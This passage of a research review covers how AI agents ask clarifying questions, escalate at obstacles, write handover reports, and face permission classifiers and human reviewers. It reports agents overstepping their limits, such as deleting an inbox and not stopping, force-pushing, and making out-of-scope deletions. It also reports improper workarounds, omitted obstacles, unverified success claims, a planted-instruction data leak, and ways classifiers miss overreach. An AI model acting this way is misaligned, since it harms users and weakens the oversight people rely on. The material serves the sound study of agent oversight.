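An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They used 84 task variants with information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the model usually needed with complete instructions. The agents could not ask for anything, so the results, from more than 6,000 runs, show how much an answer helps, whether or not an agent would have asked for it.

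Their starting point is a simple upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is how much an answer at time t would improve the success rate, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. Suppose an answer at the start would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, and three quarters of the actions so far depended on the missing fact. An answer now can add at most a quarter of those 40 points, or 10 points. C(t) should rise quickly when the goal is unclear, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. It should rise more slowly when the agent doesn't know which data to use, because this affects only some steps.

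The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks usually take 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs take 1 to 121.

| Missing information | Full information | Answer at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repairs | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
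| Data source, code repairs | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, an answer about the goal was almost as good as complete instructions at 10%. By 30%, it had lost most of its value, and the success rate was 50%. An answer about the data source was less valuable at first but lost its value more gradually. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

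Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Their figures for code repairs contradict this. When the goal was unclear, even an answer 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The halfway limit assumes that an agent cannot undo what it has done, but an agent can usually rewrite code. The figures also make late answers look better than they are, because some of these repairs normally took a single action, so "early" and "late" answers arrived at the same moment. Purchases are harder to undo than code changes, because a supplier may not take back timber it has already cut.

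In 300 sessions of simulated office work, agents that decided for themselves when to ask questions asked fairly late. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so the model that asked more often did not succeed more often, though the models differ in many other ways.

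Taken together with HiL-Bench, this means an agent should settle the goal early, even though it can't see most gaps until it has looked around. A sensible compromise is to start with work that doesn't commit it to anything. The purchasing agent can read the stock records, past orders and suppliers' terms, ask about anything they don't answer, and only then place an order.

### Looking for gaps as a separate job

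A model that is fixing code must also check whether the request is missing details. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split these two jobs between separate agents. They tested the system on real software problems from which they had removed important details. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

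*CONTRA* (October 2026), a follow-up, reports that this method still misses many necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA collects a wide range of possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change what the program does. When limited to five questions per task, it had the best balance of precision and recall with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

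*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a single agent that gives two separate ratings. Before each action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference, which the agent would have to guess. If the rating reaches a set limit, the agent must ask. The agent also rates its confidence in the action. Separating the ratings matters because an agent can be sure how to place an order but unsure which hinges the manager wants. According to the paper, the two ratings work better than existing methods on several benchmarks.

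Giving a model the same request several times can reveal gaps in the request. If the answers differ, the agent has good reason to ask for clarification, but agreement does not show that the request was clear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) explains that coding models frequently settle on the same wrong reading every time, with no sign that the request was incomplete.

### Obstacles that only a person can remove

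An obstacle at least leaves evidence that an agent could notice. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents respond to obstacles. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, consists of 102 software repairs that agents can normally attempt, with one of twelve obstacles added to the agent's working environment. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

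| Kind of obstacle | Number | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent has no permission to change the source files | Check permitted remedies, then hand over |
| Testing blocked | 3 | The agent cannot read the test files | Finish the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The connection fails twice, then recovers | Try again |
| Nothing to repair | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

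Mixing temporary faults with lasting barriers prevents an agent from doing well with one fixed habit. It fails on the temporary faults if it hands over to a human at the first error, and on the lasting barriers if it never hands over.

Chen and colleagues then had to decide when an agent has seen enough evidence. For each obstacle, they wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that lists what is needed. If the agent may not change the source files, it must have had an edit refused and either seen that the files belong to the system administrator or tried and failed to change their permissions. If a software package is missing, the agent must have tried to install it. If the connection is lost, the agent must have seen three failures in a row, because a temporary fault would clear after two. The agent has enough evidence at the first step where it has met every item on the card. This rule is reasonable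 for scoring, but meeting it doesn't prove that no remedy exists.

With lasting barriers, agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of them kept going until the budget ran out. They could have stopped honestly at any point, since the submission tool had a field for reporting that a repair was unverified.

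The researchers next gave the agents a tool for escalating to a person and told them to use it for lasting problems. The share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the number of calls agents made after they had sufficient evidence fell to 17.5. The agents still took just as long to find the evidence, so the change affected what they did after finding it. Because the tool and the instruction were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Some agents had also tried improper workarounds once they had the evidence, and these became much rarer with the change.

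The benefit varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted its budget in 26% of runs, down from 90%. The two GPT-5.6 models had never exhausted theirs, but they still stopped sooner, after about two and four further calls instead of ten or eleven. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 19.7% of runs. It generally submitted its work as unverified instead, which was honest but left people not knowing what help it needed.

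Agents can also escalate too early. In ten of the 816 runs with the temporary connection fault, the agent handed over although the connection would have recovered. Nine of those ten agents were running GPT-5.6 Terra. None of the ten runs delivered a repair, and in all of them the agent first met the fault in its file editor. Terra handed over in nine of the 15 runs where the fault first appeared in the editor, but in none of the 87 where it first appeared in the command line. Agents may have treated a failed editor as a more serious obstacle than a failed command, but the runs don't establish this. In 14 other runs that began with the same editor failure, Terra and Kimi K2.5 continued working. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests.

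### Reminders from the harness

Because Qwen seldom used the tool, Chen and colleagues also tried having the harness track the evidence, using fixed rules to check each tool call and its result. When the results showed a refused edit to a file, the file's owner, and a refused change to its permissions, the harness added a reminder to the model's input. The reminder contained these three observations, a request to consider what work was still possible, and a partly completed handover report. The agent could still continue.

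The test used 102 new tasks and Qwen3-Coder 30B, which had the escalation tool in both conditions. When the agent escalated, a script removed the obstacle and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

| Outcome | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated at a lasting barrier | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Solved the task in the end | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Solved tasks with no obstacle | 50.3% | 49.0% |

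The averages understate the effect because they include one barrier, a lost connection, for which the harness sent no reminder. Repeated connection errors look the same whether the fault is temporary or lasting. Across the other four barriers, escalations rose from 5% to 39% and solved tasks from 2% to 21%. The gain was clearest when the agent lacked permission to change the source files. With reminders, it escalated in 79 of 102 runs, up from 4, and solved the task in 43, up from 2.

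The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the partly completed report, and it used one fairly weak model that had been especially unlikely to escalate. A script also removed each obstacle immediately, whereas a manager might take until the next morning. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can benefit when someone or something brings the evidence together, even if all of it is already in the agent's own record.

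A purchasing agent's harness could apply similar rules. It would issue a reminder after two rejected logins and a message that the account is suspended, but not after one slow page.

### What a handover report should contain

An agent that stops at the right time can still leave a person with a lot to work out. ImpasseBench's escalation tool produced a report with fields for the problem's category, a summary, evidence, what the agent had tried, why it could not continue, the action it requested and the condition for resuming. GPT-5.6 Terra then rated 3,149 of these reports without being told which model had written them.

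Terra judged that the recipient could act immediately on 74.1% of the reports and would need clarification on the rest. Almost every report fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely, and this accounted for nearly all the reports that needed clarification. The form had no field specifically for progress, which probably explains much of the problem.

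How often a model escalates is a poor guide to how well it reports. Kimi K2.5 submitted a report in 82.0% of blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its reports were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B submitted far fewer reports, but 86.9% of them were sufficient. Across all blocked runs, including those that produced no report, about 54% ended with a report that a person could use immediately. Terra's own reports received the highest rating, 92.1%, but human readers might have ranked the models differently.

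A better form would ask for progress directly. The example below supposes that a fabric supplier has suspended the furniture maker's account.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The action that failed, what it concerned and the exact error | The supplier's site refuses the order for 40 metres of grey wool: "account suspended" |
| Evidence | Observations that point to the cause | The same message appeared at 09:10 and 09:40. The help page says only the account holder can lift a suspension |
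| Attempts | Remedies already tried, with their results | Logged in again and got the same message. Orders at other suppliers still work |
| Progress | What is finished, unfinished and unchecked | Nine of this week's twelve orders are placed. The wool order is drafted but not sent, and two orders that depend on it have not been started. One delivery date is unconfirmed |
| Help needed | A specific action that the recipient can take | Phone the supplier and have the account reinstated |
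| Condition for resuming | Something the agent can check for itself | The account page shows "active" and accepts the draft order |

If the agent reports the evidence and what it has already tried, the manager doesn't have to repeat the diagnosis. Reporting its progress helps prevent a second, more expensive mistake. If the manager gives up on the website and buys the wool by phone, they also need to delete the draft order, or the agent may send it as soon as the account works again.

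The condition for resuming should also be specific enough for the agent to check. "When the problem is fixed" leaves the agent to guess, but it can check an account page every hour without troubling anyone. A good example from ImpasseBench is a report by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked for permission to write to a folder and said it would resume once the folder and its files were writable. However, Flash made 30 tool calls between having enough evidence and writing the report, so a report's quality doesn't show that the agent wrote it promptly.

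For purchasing, the form also needs a deadline, because otherwise the manager may read the report after the fabric has sold out. Coding benchmarks have little need for one.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

A delegator who receives no handover report may reasonably assume nothing went wrong. In ImpasseBench, an agent that ran out of budget left no final report, even though it had hit the obstacle dozens of steps earlier.

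Agents also did badly when the bug they were asked to fix was already gone. They left the code unchanged and reported this, as they should have, in only 10.7% of runs, although in most runs they had seen the code behave correctly before they changed it. The escalation tool hardly helped, raising the rate to 11.5%. Agents seem to have particular trouble reporting that the task itself is mistaken. A purchasing agent with the same problem would order more varnish because its instructions mention a shortage, although the stockroom is full.

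The available figures don't show how often agents falsely report success. In the ImpasseBench runs where the researchers wanted to check such claims, agents said 5,674 times that they had verified a repair. The researchers found enough evidence to settle only 54 of these claims, and it supported 37 and contradicted 17. They don't estimate an overall rate because the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%.

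Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, a simple fix that depends on the model following them. The harness already has every error message, so it can attach the unresolved ones to the final report whether or not the model mentions them.

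## Permission checks that sort actions into run, block or ask

An agent that misses a gap in its instructions may do something its user never wanted. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), coding agents given harmless but incomplete instructions for maintaining computer systems crossed at least one limit on what they should do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A permission check can catch such actions even when the agent has no doubts.

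### Why something other than the agent decides

Telling an agent to ask before doing anything risky does not guarantee that it will. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. No software enforced the request, just as none enforces a budget that exists only in the agent's instructions.

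*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives another reason for using a separate model to review the main agent's actions in OpenAI's Codex. Developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, which pressures it to treat a required approval as an obstacle. The separate model only has to judge whether one proposed action should run. This narrower task also makes it easier to test, since a firm can replay past actions through it and see what it would have blocked.

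### Sorting actions by their consequences

A check can sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, how far their effects reach, how serious a mistake would be and whether the delegator authorised them. The table applies these criteria to the furniture maker's purchasing agent.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Reach | Possible cost | Authorised? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock records | Nothing changes | The firm | None | Yes | Run |
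| Order €40 of screws from an approved supplier | Usually | One supplier | €40 | Yes | Run |
| Order €3,400 of timber | Not once the supplier cuts it | One supplier | €3,400 | Only with approval | Ask |
| Cancel every open order after a request to "tidy up the order list" | Perhaps not | Twelve suppliers | Lost production | Unclear | Ask |
| Post the firm's negotiated prices on a public website | No | Anyone | Worse terms from suppliers | No | Block |

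Authorisation doesn't follow from the other three properties. A €40 order from a supplier who isn't on the approved list would do little harm, but the manager has still ruled it out.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends three levels of approval. Reading needs no approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers.

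### Why a list of tools is not enough

The simplest check is a list of which tools may run. It is fast and predictable, and it works well for tools that can only read. For most other tools, the name alone is not enough to judge whether an action is safe. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the permission check in the coding tool Cursor and gives the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file. Similarly, sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. The purchasing agent would use the same tool to order a box of screws and a year's supply of timber.

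Yan tested how well a language model could use a tool's name, description and accepted inputs to label its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one kind of action, a check based on these labels let through 14% of the tools that could perform it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Many of the 120 tools were deliberately hard to classify, so the labels might be more accurate for ordinary tools. Even a perfect label describes only what a tool can do and doesn't distinguish one use of it from another.

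Fixed rules also can't express much of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in instruction files for Claude Code. Its highest estimate was that the product's built-in controls could enforce about 17% of them. For example, the controls can't enforce "never commit secrets", because a pattern that matches a command or a folder can't recognise a password inside a file.

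When narrow lists cause too many interruptions, people write broader ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rule for allowing commands by June 2026, and many of these rules let almost any program run.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to constant prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Together with the product's current documentation, it gives this order for most actions:

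1. The harness applies the user's firm rules, which can forbid an action or always require a person's approval.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost anything.
3. Edits inside the project folder generally run too, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that records every change.
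4. Other actions, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier.

The classifier is a second language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

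The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, and the tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When the user's messages were removed too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

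This leaves the classifier without some useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic has since given it a few checked facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Anthropic now divides the classifier's blocking rules into hard and soft ones. A hard rule, such as the one against sending secrets to outsiders, applies even if the user asks for the action. Soft rules cover destructive actions that are sometimes legitimate. A listed exception or a specific request from the user can override a soft rule. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Anthropic's harness blocks the action.

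### What the published error rates mean

When Claude Code asked for approval each time, users accepted 93% of the prompts, so most prompts interrupted people without changing anything. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Over 1,000 harmless actions, that is about four mistaken blocks instead of 85. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 98% (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰), so a long run has to be able to continue after a mistaken block.

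The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. The 17% represents about nine actions, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

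### Why a block goes to the agent first

When the classifier blocks an action, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness brings in a person, or ends the session if there is no way to reach one.

The error rates help explain this choice. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreach. Over 1,000 actions, the classifier would block about four harmless ones and, on average, 0.83 overreaching ones, so roughly five of every six blocks would be false alarms. If each block went to the user, many of the old interruptions would return. An agent can often find another way to do the work, so after a false alarm it usually needs only one more attempt.

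Three denials in a row are much stronger evidence than one that something is wrong. If false alarms were independent, the chance that three given harmless actions would all cause one would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. But false alarms can share a cause. For instance, if the classifier lacks the information that a storage site belongs to the firm, it may block every upload to it. A person still needs to step in to supply that information.

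The limit of 20 works less well for long runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the limits for Codex's check are three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. Old denials drop out of the 50-review count, which seems better suited to an agent that works for days.

### What a person has consented to

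In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and can destroy other people's work. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

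Anthropic's current rules require the user to have described the exact action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not. Similarly, when a user overrules a denial in Codex, the approval covers only that exact action for one retry, which the reviewing model still checks. By the same principle, the manager's approval of a €3,400 timber order on 11 June wouldn't cover an identical order a week later. The manager would have to explicitly grant a standing permission to cover future orders.

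*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people rarely state what an agent may not do. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 tasks that deliberately left such limits unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Some of these never reached the classifier, but among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work.

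*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why checks fail. In one task, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files, and the hidden answer key permits it to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the action. When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and submitted the same action again, the check blocked it.

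They repeated this for 143 out-of-scope actions by three products.

| Check | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of these 143 actions, nothing in the request or the tool results had revealed the rule the action broke. A careful person with the same information might also have approved them, so calling these errors of judgement is a bit harsh. Claude Code's figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three runs on those actions and requests gave 10, 13 and 16 misses. The statements also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy manager's instructions may not be.

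Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code when the researchers used a stronger model from the same company. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage and the harness treated each refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits also helped the agents themselves. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The furniture maker may prevent more out-of-scope actions by adding a sentence such as "cancel only orders that you placed this month" than by using a better classifier.

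Even when the limits were clear, the check missed some commands because it lacked context. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a classifier that can't read earlier tool results can't identify the job's owner. In a version of the check that the researchers built for comparison, adding those results cut the miss rate on such commands from 60% to 4%. Anthropic removes the results to protect against instructions planted in them, so the designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of missed commands.

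Codex's weakness was in how it combined authorisation with risk. In one run, it recognised 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, mostly because the harm seemed small or reversible. Approving such actions may be sensible when the user's wishes are vague, but low risk shouldn't override a limit the user has stated.

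### How other products divide the work

Codex, like Cursor, reviews only the actions that simpler controls don't settle. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks it can reach. Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users for all 720 actions.

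The Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including tool results and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's private reasoning.

Cursor's classifier can open project files before it decides, to check what a script would do. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The developers also run the classifier on the same case several times. If the results are split, such as six allows and four blocks, they take this as a sign that the policy is unclear and rewrite the policy.

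Cursor's 4% includes justified blocks, while Claude Code's 0.4% counts only mistaken ones, so the figures don't show that Cursor is ten times stricter. Codex's comparable figure is about 1% of reviewed actions, but a larger sandbox or a longer list of allowed commands would change which actions are reviewed, and so could change that figure. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions Cursor's classifier misses, so its low interruption rate is weak evidence of safety.

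Yan compared three ways of sharing decisions between people and software. The 113 participants, who had no software background, oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They either were asked to approve each action, answered only when a model escalated one, or set their own rules beforehand. Those who set rules chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask first, or was blocked when it came to spending money, sending information, deleting things or reading private data.

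| Method | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Answer when a model escalates | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so they postponed most decisions until the action came up, and then they often approved it. The lower blocking rate isn't entirely a failure, because a person can reasonably welcome an action they didn't request. For example, one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and nearly everyone in all three groups allowed it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the stakes were imaginary and Yan added more people to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment.

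### Whether a classifier replaces human judgement

In auto mode, a model approves actions that a person used to approve. Anthropic describes this as arguably a step backwards for users who really do review every action, but says many users had already stopped checking. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

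Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Attempts to break the classifier have led to improvements. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented dangerous actions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

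In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have run. Willison wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Ji's and Yang's results support this caution when instructions are vague. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which removes one chance to find out what the user would allow.

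The reply is convincing for a programmer who faces hundreds of prompts a day, but it doesn't apply to every decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some experienced users do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The furniture maker can similarly use a fixed rule that sends every order above €2,000 to the manager. A budget of €60,000 allows at most 29 such orders in June, few enough for the manager to read each one.

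## What reviewers see and how well they judge

The furniture maker's manager has time to read 29 large orders a month, but careful reading helps only if the request contains the facts that matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that leaves them out. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and copies the individual invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

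The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary. To find the problem, the user has to connect the file with the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier, and then with the limit in the original request. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A payment to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, because the approval request alone would reveal it.

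### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one screen and decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's limits.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also included the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but arranged them differently. It quoted the user's limit at the top. Just above the buttons, it stated the combined consequence: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give that file to the auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind this statement, but they still had to judge whether the action broke the limit.

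| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all, and the benefit of arranging it is less certain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the combined statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

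The combined statement took about 17 seconds longer to review than the short description. That adds only about eight minutes a month for 29 orders, but 85 minutes a day for someone who answers 300 requests.

The combined statement also led people to reject more legitimate requests, which matters more when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the error rates stay the same. Reviewers with the short description would stop 4.5 violations on average and wrongly reject about 82 requests. With the combined statement, they would stop 7.6 and wrongly reject about 140. Ignoring the extra reading time, the combined statement is worth using if a violation does more than about 19 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. The error rates would probably change too, since people who rarely see a violation may start approving nearly everything.

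A reviewer's error rate, h in the cost rule for escalation, therefore depends partly on the screen, and perhaps also on which answers the screen allows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's details or add context before it runs. With this option, the manager could halve a timber order instead of rejecting it and waiting for the agent to try again.

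### Finding the consequence before showing it

Software has to work out the combined consequence before a screen can display it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records what the agent's tools actually did and ignores the agent's own account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor gives it the origins of everything that went into it:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)

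If the agent reads a stock list and some invoice rows before writing report.csv, the record lists both as sources of the file, even if the agent used nothing from the rows. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps a sensitive source from dropping out of the record. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's limit and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

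Of 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 86% of the cumulative violations, but only 60% when the researchers removed the links between files and 38% when they removed the user's limit. When the monitor could block actions, two small models carried out harmful actions in 13 of 240 attack runs, down from 110. They completed 206 of 240 harmless runs, down from 214.

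These results strongly support letting software stop clear violations, but they depend on complete records. When some records were missing, the monitor found only 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" cut the share of harmless runs completed to 77%. A purchasing agent's records will often have gaps, because some arrangements happen by phone or on a supplier's website. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

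### Reviewing finished work

Someone who delegates a task and returns when it is finished has to judge the whole result, often from a long record of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its steps, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

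In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed.

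The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a specification, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The specification took longest to review. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easier because it can show a sensible plan without showing that one step failed.

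The researchers then built an interface that linked the specification to the detailed record, and compared it with the ordinary display.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Two more correct judgements out of 48 is not a meaningful gain. People found errors faster, but with so few participants this could be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, because a confident reviewer has little reason to look further. Green check marks may have contributed to it, because the researchers, who made the annotations by hand, based them on the agent's record. A requirement therefore got a check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

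*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when it caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects in code that passed the available checks, and they stayed highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. Similarly, if an agent ordered timber of the wrong thickness, a manager would not discover the mistake by checking the invoice against the order, but could find it by comparing the order with the furniture drawings.

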